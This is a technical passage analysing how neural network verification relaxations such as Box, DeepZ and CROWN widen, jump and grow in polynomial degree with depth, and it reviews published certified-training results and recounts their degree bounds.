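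CROWN's lines are not parallel, so the distance between them varies over the interval. The average distance is (r − |c|)/2, while DeepZ's distance is constant at (r² − c²)/(2r). The two are equal when c = 0. For a neuron that has just become unstable, CROWN's average is about half DeepZ's distance.

### The recursion for a whole network

DeepZ's zonotope before ReLU layer k consists of a vector of centres c_k and a matrix E_k. It contains every point c_k + E_k·y whose variables y each lie in [−1, 1]. The columns of E_k are the zonotope's generators, and a neuron's half-width is the sum of the absolute values in its row. The first linear layer gives E₁ = εW₁. Each ReLU-linear block then produces

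E_{k+1} = W_{k+1} [Λ_k E_k | M_k],

where Λ_k is the diagonal matrix of slopes λ, M_k is the diagonal matrix of error sizes μ, and the bar means that the two sets of columns stand side by side. Stable neurons have a slope of 1 or 0 and an error size of zero. The centres become W_{k+1}(Λ_k c_k + μ_k) + b_{k+1}, where μ_k is the vector of error sizes.

If we apply this rule through the whole network, the output half-widths are

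|W_L Λ_{L−1} ⋯ Λ₁ W₁| ε𝟏 + Σ_k |W_L Λ_{L−1} ⋯ Λ_{k+1} W_{k+1}| μ_k.

The part before the sum resembles the gradient formula, with slopes between 0 and 1 in place of the zeros and ones. The sum has one term for each ReLU layer, which represents that layer's errors after the later layers carry them to the output. Positive and negative weights can cancel inside each absolute value, which is DeepZ's advantage over Box, but the terms are nonnegative and so can't cancel each other.

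The recursion also describes CAP because the two methods give the same bounds at every layer, as *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) proves.

The two-neuron example from Athavale and colleagues is small enough to follow through. Its inputs lie in [0, 1], and its hidden neurons have the inputs 1 + 0.5e₁ + 0.5e₂ and 0.5e₁ − 0.5e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are variables in [−1, 1]. The neuron with range [0, 2] is stable. The other has c = 0 and r = 1, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.25, and DeepZ replaces its output with 0.25 + 0.25e₁ − 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃. The network adds the two neurons, which gives 1.25 + 0.75e₁ + 0.25e₂ + 0.25e₃ and the bounds [0, 2.5]. The true range is [0, 2]. (The published version uses 0.5 instead of 0.25 for both the constant and the new error term and gets [0, 3]. Those bounds are valid, but looser than DeepZ's.)

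### Wider bounds make more neurons unstable

The slopes and error sizes in the recursion depend on the half-widths, which depend on the errors from earlier layers. Wider intervals are more likely to contain zero, so more neurons count as unstable. Each unstable neuron adds an error, which widens the next layer's intervals further.

We can watch this happen by extending the earlier toy network, with inputs a and b in [−1, 1]. Its linear layers each turn a pair of values into their sum and difference. If we add two more ReLU-linear blocks of the same kind, the interval widths, averaged over the two outputs, are as follows:

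| | After 1 block | After 2 blocks | After 3 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| CROWN, with y = 0 on ties | 3.5 | 4.25 | 5.56 |
| DeepZ | 4 | 5.75 | 7.41 |
| Box | 4 | 6 | 10 |

After one block, the sum r + s has a true range of [0, 2], so the ReLU that follows it is stable. DeepZ's interval is [−1, 3], so DeepZ treats the ReLU as unstable and adds an error of 0.375. CROWN's interval is [0, 3], so it treats the ReLU as stable. After two blocks, the difference output also has a true range of [0, 2], but CROWN's interval is [−1, 3] and DeepZ's is [−2.25, 3.5], so both methods relax a ReLU that is stable.

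For networks with random weights we can estimate how fast this feedback works. Take wide layers of n neurons with Kaiming initialisation and no biases. At the centre of the input box, the neurons' values have some standard deviation s, which this initialisation keeps about the same from layer to layer. While the typical half-width r is much smaller than s, about 0.8r/s of the neurons are unstable. The average error of an unstable neuron is also proportional to r, so the total error grows with r². Working out the constants, one block changes the half-width from r to about

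r + (√(2n)/(3π)) · r²/s.

At n = 400, the coefficient of r²/s is 3. It takes about 18 blocks for r to grow from 2% to 30% of s, but only three to grow from 10% to 28%. The same network can therefore have nearly exact DeepZ bounds at one radius and useless ones at a radius five times larger.

Once r is large compared with s, nearly every neuron is unstable and adds an error of about r/4. The half-width then grows by a factor of about √(n/π)/2 + √(1/2) per block, which is 6.3 at n = 400, compared with √(n/π), or 11.3, for Box. So DeepZ bounds also grow exponentially with depth once the neurons are unstable, but their growth factor is a little over half of Box's. This estimate treats the weights as random, although trained weights are not, and gives all neurons in a layer the same half-width, so it is a better guide to the shape of the growth than to its size in any particular network.

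CROWN has no equally simple recursion, because its upper and lower bounds have different coefficients. In the early stage, where the centres of the unstable neurons are spread evenly between −r and r, the average distance between CROWN's upper and lower lines is three quarters of DeepZ's. We expect CROWN's bounds to follow the same pattern but start widening rapidly at a somewhat greater depth.

### Adding up separate worst cases

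The sum in the half-width formula sets every error variable to its own worst value, but there may be no input that produces all these values together. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) analyses a similar loss of tightness in attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different words. He proves that methods that bound one operation at a time, including CROWN, replace one joint maximum with a sum of separate maxima in the second-order terms of the bound.

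Ataei measured the consequences on all the attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. His certificate, which keeps the operations coupled, was tighter than both CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of four to twenty. In larger pieces of the same model, CROWN's looseness followed the predicted excess, exceeding it only by a small factor. Attention has no ReLUs and these tests don't vary the depth, so the factors don't carry over to ReLU networks. But the tests show that the better slopes α-CROWN adds need not recover this loss on their own.

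### A single ReLU does not amplify small changes

The lower end of DeepZ's output interval for an unstable neuron is λl = ul/(u − l). Its partial derivatives are

∂/∂l = u²/(u − l)² = λ² and ∂/∂u = −l²/(u − l)² = −(1 − λ)².

If l and u each move by at most t, the lower bound moves by at most (λ² + (1 − λ)²)t to first order, where the factor multiplying t is between 1/2 and 1. The upper bound is u, so it moves by at most t. For the interval [−0.5, 1.5], λ is 0.75, and the lower bound's derivatives are 0.5625 with respect to l and −0.0625 with respect to u, so the lower bound changes little when u changes.

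The slope λ also moves, and backsubstitution passes this change on to later layers. Its derivatives are λ/(u − l) with respect to l and (1 − λ)/(u − l) with respect to u, so the slope can change quickly when the interval is narrow. But the values it multiplies are never larger than u − l, so the resulting movement is again at most about t.

The linear layers amplify movements in the bounds. Each neuron takes one bound from each input, multiplies its movement by the absolute value of that input's weight, and adds up the results. If these absolute values sum to 8, a movement of t in every input bound can become 8t. The same sum makes Box widths grow, although DeepZ can cancel part of this growth when the same change in the input moves several neurons.

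For a single neuron, lowering l or raising u always lowers DeepZ's lower bound, so a larger input interval gives an output interval that contains the old one. This doesn't always hold for whole networks. Take the earlier neuron with input x = x₀ + 0.5, x₀ in [−ε, ε] and output y, and suppose that a skip connection lets a later layer compute y − 0.7x, which is never negative. DeepZ's lower bound on this quantity is −0.025 at ε = 1 but rises to 0 at ε = 1.25, because the slope λ has fallen to exactly 0.7 and the x terms cancel.

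### CROWN's bounds can jump

The same reversal is much more abrupt in CROWN. For y = ReLU(x) on the region [−0.9, 1], −l is smaller than u, so CROWN uses the lower line y = x and gets a lower bound of −0.9. Extending the region to [−1, 1] makes −l equal to u, so CROWN switches to the lower line y = 0 and the lower bound improves by 0.9, to 0.

Jovanović and colleagues show the jump by changing a weight instead of the region. In their example, x lies in [−1, 1] and the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN's lower bound is 1. When w becomes positive, the bound drops to almost 0 and then rises at the same rate as w. CROWN-IBP (R) has the same jumps because it uses CROWN's lines for its final bounds.

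hBox jumps at a different point, when l reaches zero and it replaces the constant bounds with the exact equation y = x. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), their difference is always zero. hBox's lower bound on it approaches −2 as w rises towards 1 and becomes 0 when w reaches 1.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that the output bounds of Box and DeepZ are continuous in the weights. For DeepZ, the main step is to check what happens when a neuron changes between stable and unstable. As l approaches zero from below, λ tends to 1 and both of DeepZ's lines approach y = x. As u approaches zero from above, λ tends to 0 and both lines approach y = 0. Jovanović and colleagues also shifted all first-layer weights of a normally trained five-layer MNIST network together, and observed more jumps for CROWN than for the other relaxations. Such jumps could disrupt training by gradient descent.

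Increasing the input radius ε cannot make CROWN switch its lower line for a neuron in the first ReLU layer. CROWN chooses that line by checking whether −l ≥ u, which is the same as checking whether the centre of the neuron's interval, c = (l + u)/2, is at most 0. In the first layer, c doesn't depend on ε. In later layers it does, because the relaxed ReLUs in earlier layers don't widen their intervals evenly in both directions.

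Two ReLU layers are enough for CROWN's lower bound to tighten as the input interval widens. Consider the network ReLU(1 − ReLU(x₀ − 1)), with x₀ in [−ε, ε]. For ε between 1 and 3, CROWN bounds the input of the outer ReLU by [2 − ε, 1]. When ε is between 2 and 3, this ReLU is unstable and its lower line is y = x, so the lower bound on the network's output falls from 0 towards −1 as ε grows. At ε = 3 the interval is [−1, 1], the lower line changes to y = 0 and the bound returns to 0. An implementation that raises negative bounds on ReLU outputs to zero would hide the problem here, but it could not apply the same correction to a later layer that combines several of these outputs.

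CROWN may therefore fail to certify an image at one radius and succeed at a larger one. The bounds are still valid, since a proof for a large region also covers every smaller region inside it. But a binary search for the largest certified radius doesn't test radii above a failure, so when CROWN's bounds jump, it can return a radius that is correct but smaller than CROWN could certify.

### Measured tightness on eight networks

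The areas under the certification curves from Jovanović and colleagues have a convenient interpretation. The curves give percentages, so the area divided by 100 is roughly the average radius at which a relaxation can certify a test image, with uncertifiable images counting as zero. CROWN's 3.36 on the standard MNIST network means an average of about 0.034, and Box's 0.73 means about 0.007. The full results are:

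| Network | Training | Box | hBox | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | standard | 0.73 | 1.76 | 2.15 | 3.00 | 3.36 |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.91 | 4.76 | 4.20 | 9.21 | 9.77 |
| MNIST, convolutional | PGD, ε = 0.3 | 1.94 | 10.45 | 8.85 | 20.97 | 22.75 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | standard | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 1.11 | 1.19 |
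| CIFAR-10, convolutional | standard | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| MNIST, fully connected | standard | 0.47 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 2.63 | 2.86 |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD, ε = 0.1 | 0.63 | 2.70 | 2.73 | 6.21 | 6.74 |
| MNIST, fully connected | PGD, ε = 0.3 | 2.22 | 11.44 | 13.55 | 21.57 | 22.63 |

The largest radius tested was 0.07 for standard training, 0.15 for PGD at 0.1 and 0.4 for PGD at 0.3, so the areas are best compared within a row. CROWN beats DeepZ by only 5% to 12% in every row, and Box by a factor of 4.6 to about 14. Even so, CROWN certified only 11.9% of test images at ε = 0.3 on the convolutional network trained with PGD at that radius, although 91% withstood the attack.

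These networks are too shallow to show much about the effect of depth. Seven have two ReLU layers, and the CIFAR-10 network has three. CROWN-IBP (R) has between 39% and 64% of CROWN's area on the seven, and about 14% on the CIFAR-10 network. We would expect this drop if errors in the Box intermediate bounds build up from layer to layer, but the dataset and layer sizes also differ.

### Networks trained on Box bounds

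The Box-trained network on which Box beat both DeepZ and CROWN comes from a larger experiment, in which Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with each of five relaxations and certified them with all five. The DeepZ and CROWN column headings in the results table appear to be swapped. A separate table of main results also gives the figures for networks trained and certified with the same relaxation, and all eight DeepZ and CROWN entries match only if we exchange the two headings. The printed headings give 25.5% for DeepZ and 3.7% for CROWN on the Box-trained fully connected network, so the figures should be 3.7% for DeepZ and 25.5% for CROWN.

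With the headings corrected, these are the shares of MNIST test images certified at ε = 0.3 for the five-layer fully connected network:

| Trained with | Box | hBox | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 74% | 74% | 64.5% | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| hBox | 57% | 57% | 10.8% | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 1.8% | 10.4% | 70.5% | 37.4% | 56.8% |
| DeepZ | 0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 64.2% | 63.5% |
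| CROWN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 54.3% | 57.3% |

CROWN-IBP (R) and full CROWN use the same lines in the final pass and differ only in where their intermediate bounds come from. On the Box-trained network, using CROWN's lines only in the final pass, as CROWN-IBP (R) does, lowers the certified share of images from 74% to 64.5%. Using them for the intermediate bounds as well, as full CROWN does, lowers it to 25.5%. Most of the loss therefore comes from the intermediate bounds, as the feedback described above would predict.

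The radius matters too. For a three-layer convolutional network trained on Box bounds, Box certified 94.6% of the images at ε = 0.1, CROWN 92.9% and DeepZ 92.3%. At ε = 0.3 the shares were 86.8%, 46.7% and 12.4%. (The best Box-trained network at each radius can come from a different training run, so this is not one network tested at two radii.)

Lyu and colleagues attribute CROWN's failure on Box-trained networks to its lower line, y = x, which falls below Box's constant 0 wherever x is negative. This line leaves a smaller area between the lower and upper lines, but a smaller area does not guarantee a better final bound. Training on Box bounds adjusts the weights to constant lines, so a method that uses other lines can do much worse.

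They prove that if CROWN always uses y = 0 as the lower line for unstable neurons, its bounds are never looser than Box's, on any network. The same holds for CROWN-IBP (R) and for LBP (linear bound propagation), their version of CROWN that takes less computation. LBP carries linear functions of the input forward through the network and needs only one step of backsubstitution per layer.

They tested both rules on a large CIFAR-10 network trained on Box bounds, at ε = 8/255. The table gives the verified error and the average lower bound on the correct class's score minus a rival's:

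| Method | Error, CROWN's usual rule | Score margin, usual rule | Error, always y = 0 | Score margin, always y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 70.10% | 2.125 | 70.10% | 2.125 |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 85.66% | −12.0 | 70.01% | 2.152 |
| LBP | 100% | −245,860 | 70.05% | 2.128 |

Under the usual rule, LBP's average margin is more than 100,000 times worse than Box's. CROWN-IBP (R) uses the same rule, but its margin falls only to −12 because its intermediate bounds come from Box. The comparison omits full CROWN because it needed more than the graphics card's 12 GB of memory.

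Always using y = 0 as the lower line fixes the loose bounds, but they end up only slightly tighter than Box's, because every method treats the many inactive neurons of a Box-trained network in the same way. On a normally trained MNIST network, however, Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN's usual rule generally gave tighter bounds than y = 0. Jovanović and colleagues point out that a fixed lower line of y = 0 still leaves jumps, now at l = 0, where the neuron becomes stable and its line changes to y = x.

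Since both kinds of bounds are valid, a verifier can also compute both and keep the tighter one at each neuron. Jordan and colleagues give a version of this for zonotopes. When a separate box cuts off part of the zonotope entering a ReLU layer, their method outputs a strictly smaller zonotope than DeepZ does.

### How far back does substitution need to go?

Substituting back to the input for every layer takes a lot of memory as well as time. Lyu and colleagues report that full CROWN used more than 12 GB for a single CIFAR-10 image on a convolutional network with only four layers. Their method, Relaxed-CROWN-v, goes back at most v layers, then substitutes the linear functions of the input already computed for the layer it has reached. LBP is the case v = 1. On a small MNIST network, Box took 0.006 seconds per image, LBP 0.027 and CROWN 0.25, and LBP's bounds were between the other two in tightness.

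In *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) built a compiler that turns short descriptions of verification methods into fast programs. They used it to run CROWN (under the name DeepPoly) with every possible limit on the number of backsubstitution steps. Their 32 networks cover MNIST and CIFAR-10 and include both fully connected and convolutional layers.

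The benefit of substituting further back depended on how the networks had been trained. With standard training, the bounds generally kept getting more precise as substitution went further back. With PGD training, precision improved over the first few steps and then levelled off, so the remaining steps only added running time. The six networks presented in most detail have three to six layers, so it is unclear whether a few steps would be enough in a much deeper PGD-trained network.

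Singh and colleagues measured an average precision of 23% for Box and 74% for CROWN over the 32 networks. A hybrid with DeepZ in the early layers, Box in the middle and CROWN at the end reached 51%, and another variant that reuses expressions from earlier substitutions instead of recomputing them reached 53%. They also tried keeping a DeepZ zonotope alongside CROWN's linear bounds at every neuron. This took longer than CROWN alone on all 32 networks and was exactly as precise.

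## How does each block make the response to a first-layer weight change less linear?

In DeepZ and CROWN, the numerator and denominator of the slope λ = u/(u − l) both depend on the first-layer weights. Later layers multiply and add these fractions, so the formula for the output bounds becomes more complicated with every block. In *Certified Defenses*, an early version of their paper on the paradox of certified training, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured this effect by counting powers of the weight change.

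As before, the first-layer weights shift by δ along a fixed gradient while everything else stays constant. The degree of a bound is the highest power of δ in its numerator or denominator.

Jovanović and colleagues consider a high degree a drawback because gradient descent computes each step from the tangent at the current weights. The tangent matches a bound that is linear in δ exactly until the next kink, but if the bound curves, the approximation gets worse as the step gets longer.

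### Why only the first layer moves

Shifting only the first layer keeps the calculation tractable and separates the effect of the relaxation from the effect of multiplying weights across layers, which occurs in every deep network. A path through five linear layers multiplies five weights. If all five contained δ, the network's output for a single fixed input would already contain δ⁵, and Box bounds would also have degree 5. When only the first layer shifts, the output for any fixed input is piecewise linear in δ, so none of the powers in the count come from multiplying shifted weights together.

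The count assumes that every layer has M neurons. It takes the worst case over which ReLUs are unstable and which lines the verifier uses, so its results are upper limits on the degree. It also covers only one piece of the function at a time, because the bound switches to a different formula when a weight changes sign or a neuron changes between stable and unstable.

### Box and hBox stay at degree 1

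All the relaxations start from the same exact bounds on the first linear layer. The weights there are linear in δ, so the bounds are too, until a weight changes sign and the verifier switches to the other end of that input's range.

At a ReLU, Box either leaves a bound unchanged or replaces it with zero. The next linear layer adds up these bounds with fixed weights. Neither step multiplies two quantities that contain δ, so the degree in δ is still 1 at the output, at any network depth.

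hBox substitutes back towards the input, but the result is the same. Its bounds on an unstable ReLU are the constants 0 and u, where u has degree 1. Through linear layers and stable ReLUs, the substitution only multiplies fixed weights together until it reaches the first layer, where it picks up a single factor containing δ.

### Adding M fractions

For an unstable neuron, DeepZ's lower line is λx and its upper line is λx − λl. At the first ReLU layer, u and l are linear in δ, so λ is a ratio of two linear functions of δ. DeepZ multiplies λ by x, whose bounds have degree 1 in δ. The product has δ² in the numerator and δ in the denominator, so the degree after the first ReLU is 2.

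The next linear layer adds up M of these fractions, one from each neuron, and they generally have different denominators. To write the sum as a single fraction, we need a common denominator. With two simple fractions, this gives

1/(1 + δ) + 1/(2 + δ) = (3 + 2δ) / ((1 + δ)(2 + δ)).

Each fraction on the left has degree 1, but their sum has degree 2. With M fractions of degree N, the common denominator is the product of all M denominators, so its degree can reach MN. Each numerator is multiplied by the other M − 1 denominators, which brings its degree to N + (M − 1)N = MN. The layer's weights and biases are constants, so they don't affect the degree.

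A linear layer therefore multiplies the degree by M. The degree was 2 after the first ReLU, so it is 2M after the next linear layer.

### Why later ReLUs triple the degree

From the second ReLU layer on, the bounds l and u are themselves fractions. Write l = p₁/q₁ and u = p₂/q₂, where all four polynomials have degree N. The slope is then

λ = u/(u − l) = p₂q₁ / (p₂q₁ − p₁q₂).

Each product contains two polynomials of degree N, so λ has degree 2N. At the first ReLU, l and u had no denominators, so λ had degree only 1.

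DeepZ multiplies λ by x, which has degree N, and the result has degree 3N. The constant −λl in the upper line doesn't raise this any further. If x = p₃/q₃, the whole upper line simplifies to

λ(x − l) = p₂(p₃q₁ − p₁q₃) / ((p₂q₁ − p₁q₂)q₃),

where the numerator and the denominator each have degree 3N.

Each later ReLU thus multiplies the degree by 3, and the linear layer after it multiplies the degree by M. If B is the number of ReLU-linear blocks after the first one, the output bounds have a degree of at most

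2M · (3M)^B = 2 · 3^B · M^(B+1).

### Two ReLUs in a row

Jovanović (2022), in *Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training*, remarks that sensitivity is harder to illustrate on a toy example than CROWN's jumps are. With one neuron per layer, though, we can write out the whole formula. Let x₀ lie in [−1, 1], and let the first layer compute

x₁ = (1 + δ)x₀ + 0.5.

A ReLU follows, the next layer subtracts 0.25, and a second ReLU gives the output.

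For small δ, the bounds on x₁ are −0.5 − δ and 1.5 + δ. This is the neuron from the earlier comparison of width growth and degree. DeepZ's upper bound after the first ReLU is 1.5 + δ, and its lower bound is

−(1.5 + δ)(0.5 + δ) / (2 + 2δ),

which equals −0.375 at δ = 0 and has degree 2.

Subtracting 0.25 gives an upper bound of 1.25 + δ and a lower bound of

−(δ² + 2.5δ + 1.25) / (2 + 2δ).

The degree is still 2 because there is only one fraction and the constant doesn't add a new denominator. This matches the rule that a linear layer multiplies the degree by M, since M is 1 here.

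At the second ReLU, the upper bound is a straight line but the lower bound is a fraction. The slope works out as

λ = (1.25 + δ)(2 + 2δ) / ((1.5 + δ)(2.5 + 3δ)),

or 2/3 at δ = 0. When DeepZ multiplies this slope by the lower bound, the factor 2 + 2δ cancels, and the new lower bound is

−(1.25 + δ)(δ² + 2.5δ + 1.25) / ((1.5 + δ)(2.5 + 3δ)).

At δ = 0 it equals −0.417. The numerator now contains δ³, so the second ReLU has raised the degree from 2 to 3. The general rule allows a degree of up to 6. The upper bound is still a straight line, 1.25 + δ.

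Box gives [0, 1.5 + δ] after the first ReLU and [0, 1.25 + δ] after the second. Both intervals equal the true ranges, and all the bounds are linear in δ.

The same formulas tell us how the bounds respond to the input radius. Multiplying x₀ by 1 + δ affects x₁ in the same way as widening the input range to [−(1 + δ), 1 + δ], so we can replace 1 + δ with ε everywhere. DeepZ's lower bound after the first ReLU becomes

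−(ε + 0.5)(ε − 0.5) / (2ε).

The counting rules also apply to larger networks, because the first layer's bounds are linear in ε when the weights are fixed. The degree therefore also limits how complicated the response to the radius can be.

### How CROWN reaches the same degree

CROWN's lower line for an unstable neuron has a slope of 0 or 1, so it does not raise the degree of the bound. In the chain of two ReLUs, CROWN's bounds on the output are −0.75 − δ and 1.25 + δ, which are both linear in δ. Its upper lines have slope λ, but λ cancels because the maximum falls at the end of each neuron's interval, where the upper line meets the ReLU graph.

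This no longer has to happen when a layer combines neurons that reach their maxima at different inputs. Let a and b lie in [−1, 1], and let the first layer compute

p = (1 + δ)a + b − 0.5 and q = a − b,

where only one weight moves, to keep the algebra short. The output is ReLU(p) + ReLU(q). At δ = 0, p lies in [−2.5, 1.5] and q in [−2, 2], so the upper lines have slopes of 0.375 and 0.5. Their sum is largest at a = 1 and b = −1. There q reaches its maximum of 2, but p is only δ − 0.5, well inside its interval. The upper bound on the output is

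2 + (1.5 + δ)(1 + δ) / (2 + δ),

which is 2.75 at δ = 0 and has degree 2. DeepZ gives the same upper bound because it uses the same upper lines.

In the worst case, a bound in a deeper network depends on upper lines in every layer. Each line contributes a slope λ computed from l and u, which are themselves fractions, so the DeepZ calculation applies unchanged. Jovanović and colleagues therefore assign CROWN the same degree as DeepZ, 2 · 3^B · M^(B+1).

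### Box intermediate bounds remove the factor of 3

CROWN-IBP (R) uses CROWN's lines but takes l and u from Box. The Box bounds are linear in δ at every depth, so λ has degree 1 at every ReLU. Multiplying λ by an x of degree N gives degree N + 1, compared with 3N in full CROWN. The constant −λl again has degree at most N + 1, because the denominator of x always has degree less than N.

The linear layer still has to add M fractions, so one block takes the degree from N to (N + 1)M. The first block works as before and gives 2M. After one more block the degree is (2M + 1)M, or 2M² + M, and after B more it is

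2M^(B+1) + M^B + M^(B−1) + ⋯ + M.

For large M, only the first term matters. The limit for CROWN-IBP (R) is therefore about 3^B times smaller than the limit for DeepZ and CROWN, but it still grows exponentially with depth.

### The count for a five-layer network

The fully connected MNIST network in the main training experiments has linear layers with 400, 200, 100, 100 and 10 neurons, and a ReLU layer after each of the first four. That makes one initial linear layer and four ReLU-linear blocks, so B = 3. Jovanović and colleagues set M to 400, the width of the largest layer, when they compute the degree for this network. (*Certified Defenses* counts linear and ReLU layers separately and gives a formula for B that rounds up, which would make B equal to 4 here. The later version rounds down, which agrees with the derivation.)

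With M = 400, the limits after each layer are:

| After | Box, hBox | CROWN-IBP (R) | DeepZ, CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU layer 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear layer 2 | 1 | 800 | 800 |
| ReLU layer 2 | 1 | 801 | 2,400 |
| Linear layer 3 | 1 | 320,400 | 960,000 |
| ReLU layer 3 | 1 | 320,401 | 2,880,000 |
| Linear layer 4 | 1 | 128,160,400 | 1,152,000,000 |
| ReLU layer 4 | 1 | 128,160,401 | 3,456,000,000 |
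| Linear layer 5 | 1 | about 5.1 × 10¹⁰ | about 1.4 × 10¹² |

Most of the growth happens in the linear layers. They contribute a factor of 400⁴, or 2.56 × 10¹⁰, to DeepZ's final degree, while the four ReLU layers together contribute 2 · 3³ = 54. The ReLUs make this growth possible, since without their slopes the linear layers would have no fractions to add, but the width of the layers matters far more than the factor of 3. In this count, halving M would lower DeepZ's degree by a factor of 16, and switching from full CROWN to CROWN-IBP (R) lowers the degree by a factor of 27.

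These figures assume that every ReLU layer contains at least one unstable neuron. Jovanović and colleagues say this usually holds for trained networks at practical radii. It may not hold throughout training, so they also use a refined count, which drops a block from B only if every neuron in its ReLU layer is stable. The layer and the two linear layers around it then act as a single linear layer. In the five-layer network, if two of the last three ReLU layers were entirely stable, B would fall from 3 to 1 and DeepZ's limit from 1.4 × 10¹² to 960,000.

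Because the degrees are so large, they are given as logarithms to base M. The logarithm stays at 0 for Box and hBox. On this network, it reaches about 4 for CROWN-IBP (R) and about 4.7 for DeepZ and CROWN. Each further unstable block adds 1 for CROWN-IBP (R) and about 1.2 for DeepZ and CROWN.

### When there is no formula to count

The triangle relaxation keeps two lower lines, so backsubstitution has no single lower line to insert and doesn't produce a formula whose degree we could read off.

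Jovanović and colleagues offer an informal argument instead. Any mixture of the two lower lines has the form y = αx, with α between 0 and 1. They reason that such a line doesn't raise the degree, while the upper line, which has slope λ, does. They conclude that the triangle should be less sensitive than DeepZ in the average case, since both of DeepZ's lines have slope λ. However, they treat α as a constant, and the best mixture can change when the weights change.

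They note that the same reasoning applies to CROWN, which also has only one line of slope λ. In a small experiment that included the triangle, they replaced the degree with the number of lines of slope λ per unstable neuron. This number is 2 for DeepZ, 1 for CROWN, CROWN-IBP (R) and the triangle, and 0 for Box and hBox. It distinguishes DeepZ from CROWN, which the degree doesn't, but it doesn't distinguish CROWN from CROWN-IBP (R), which has a much lower degree.

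### Degree and the shape of the curve

A high degree allows a bound to have many local minima, which is what Balauca and colleagues mean by sensitivity. If a non-constant piece of the bound is a ratio of two polynomials of degree N, its derivative can be zero at no more than 2N − 2 points. When N = 1 there are no such points, so the piece either only rises or only falls.

A bound's degree is only loosely related to how often the bound turns. DeepZ's lower bound in the chain of two ReLUs has degree 3, so it could turn four times, but it only falls as δ increases from zero. Box bounds have degree 1 but can have local minima at the kinks between straight pieces, and the degree does not limit the number of kinks.

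Jovanović and colleagues also looked for the curvature in the plots for one image at ε = 0.15, the same plots that showed CROWN's jumps. As the derivation predicts, DeepZ's bound was visibly curved and Box's consisted of straight pieces. The researchers concede that sensitivity is hard to see by eye. They repeated the plots at ε = 0.3 for networks trained with each relaxation and report that DeepZ's higher sensitivity was visible on the networks trained with Box and hBox.

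## How much of the computed growth in non-linearity is real?

Jovanović and colleagues describe the degrees they compute as upper bounds, except for Box and hBox, where the result is exact. They add that the numbers still "clearly demonstrate" that some relaxations are highly sensitive. Upper bounds alone are not enough to show this, because a degree known only to be at most 1.4 × 10¹² could be 3.

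The published count is also higher than necessary because it relies on two false assumptions: that the fractions combined at a linear layer have no denominators in common, and that a fraction's numerator and denominator always have the same degree. The recount below is an original derivation, so it goes one step at a time.

### A recount for DeepZ and CROWN

At the first ReLU layer, DeepZ's product λx has a numerator of degree 2 and a denominator, the width u − l, of degree 1.

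The next linear layer adds up M of these products. Their common denominator is the product of the M widths, which has degree M. Putting a fraction over this denominator multiplies its numerator by the other M − 1 widths, so the numerator's degree becomes 2 + (M − 1) = M + 1. The published rule gives 2M. With M = 2, for example,

δ²/(1 + δ) + δ²/(2 + δ) = δ²(3 + 2δ) / ((1 + δ)(2 + δ)),

which has degree 3, while the published rule allows 4.

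Every neuron in the new layer combines the same M ReLUs with different fixed weights. The weights change only the numerators, so all the bounds in the layer share one denominator.

For the later blocks, suppose that the bounds in some layer are l = p/q and u = r/q, with the same q for every neuron. Let p and r have degree D and q have degree D − 1. In the slope, q cancels:

λ = u/(u − l) = r/(r − p).

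The slope therefore has degree D, not 2D. DeepZ multiplies it by x or by x − l. Once backsubstitution has replaced x by an expression in the inputs and evaluated it at a corner of the input box, this factor has the form n/q, where n has degree D. It has the same q because the substitution passes through the same earlier ReLUs. Each unstable neuron thus contributes a term of the form

rn / ((r − p)q).

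The common denominator of M such terms is q times all M factors r − p, which has degree (D − 1) + MD = (M + 1)D − 1. Over this denominator, each numerator has degree 2D from r and n plus (M − 1)D from the other neurons' factors, for a total of (M + 1)D.

The new bounds again have a denominator one degree below the numerator, so the same step applies to the next block. Each block multiplies the degree by M + 1. The first linear layer fits the pattern with D = 1 and q = 1, so after the first block and B more, the degree is at most

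(M + 1)^(B+1).

The limit for CROWN is the same, because it uses DeepZ's upper lines.

The published count multiplies the degree by 3M per block, while the recount multiplies it by M + 1. This removes the factor of 3, but the growth is still exponential in depth. In the chain of two ReLUs with one neuron per layer, the published limit is 6, the recount gives 4 and the actual degree is 3. The degree drops from 4 to 3 because the upper bound is a straight line, so r contains q as a factor and q cancels once more.

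The recount is also an upper limit. The first block generally reaches its limit, a degree of M + 1, if the M widths, extended as straight lines, would hit zero at M different values of δ, because the fractions then don't simplify. The derivation doesn't prove that deeper networks reach their limit.

### For CROWN-IBP (R), the growth is linear in depth

Because CROWN-IBP (R) takes l and u from Box, every slope is a ratio of two linear functions of δ, even in the last ReLU layer.

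Backsubstitution expands the final bound into a sum over paths through the network. A path passes through one neuron per ReLU layer and picks up at most one slope in each, and at its end there is one more factor that is linear in δ. All paths fit over a common denominator that contains the width u − l of every unstable neuron once. With M neurons in each of B + 1 ReLU layers, its degree is at most M(B + 1). The numerator can be one degree higher, so the limit is

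M(B + 1) + 1.

The published count grows exponentially because it multiplies the degree by M at every linear layer. But the fractions entering a linear layer already share all the denominators from earlier layers, so only the M new ones need to be included in the common denominator.

For the five-layer MNIST network with M = 400, the two counts compare as follows:

| After | DeepZ and CROWN, published | DeepZ and CROWN, recount | CROWN-IBP (R), published | CROWN-IBP (R), recount |
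|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer 2 | 800 | 401 | 800 | 401 |
| Linear layer 3 | 960,000 | 160,801 | 320,400 | 801 |
| Linear layer 4 | 1.2 × 10⁹ | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁸ | 1,201 |
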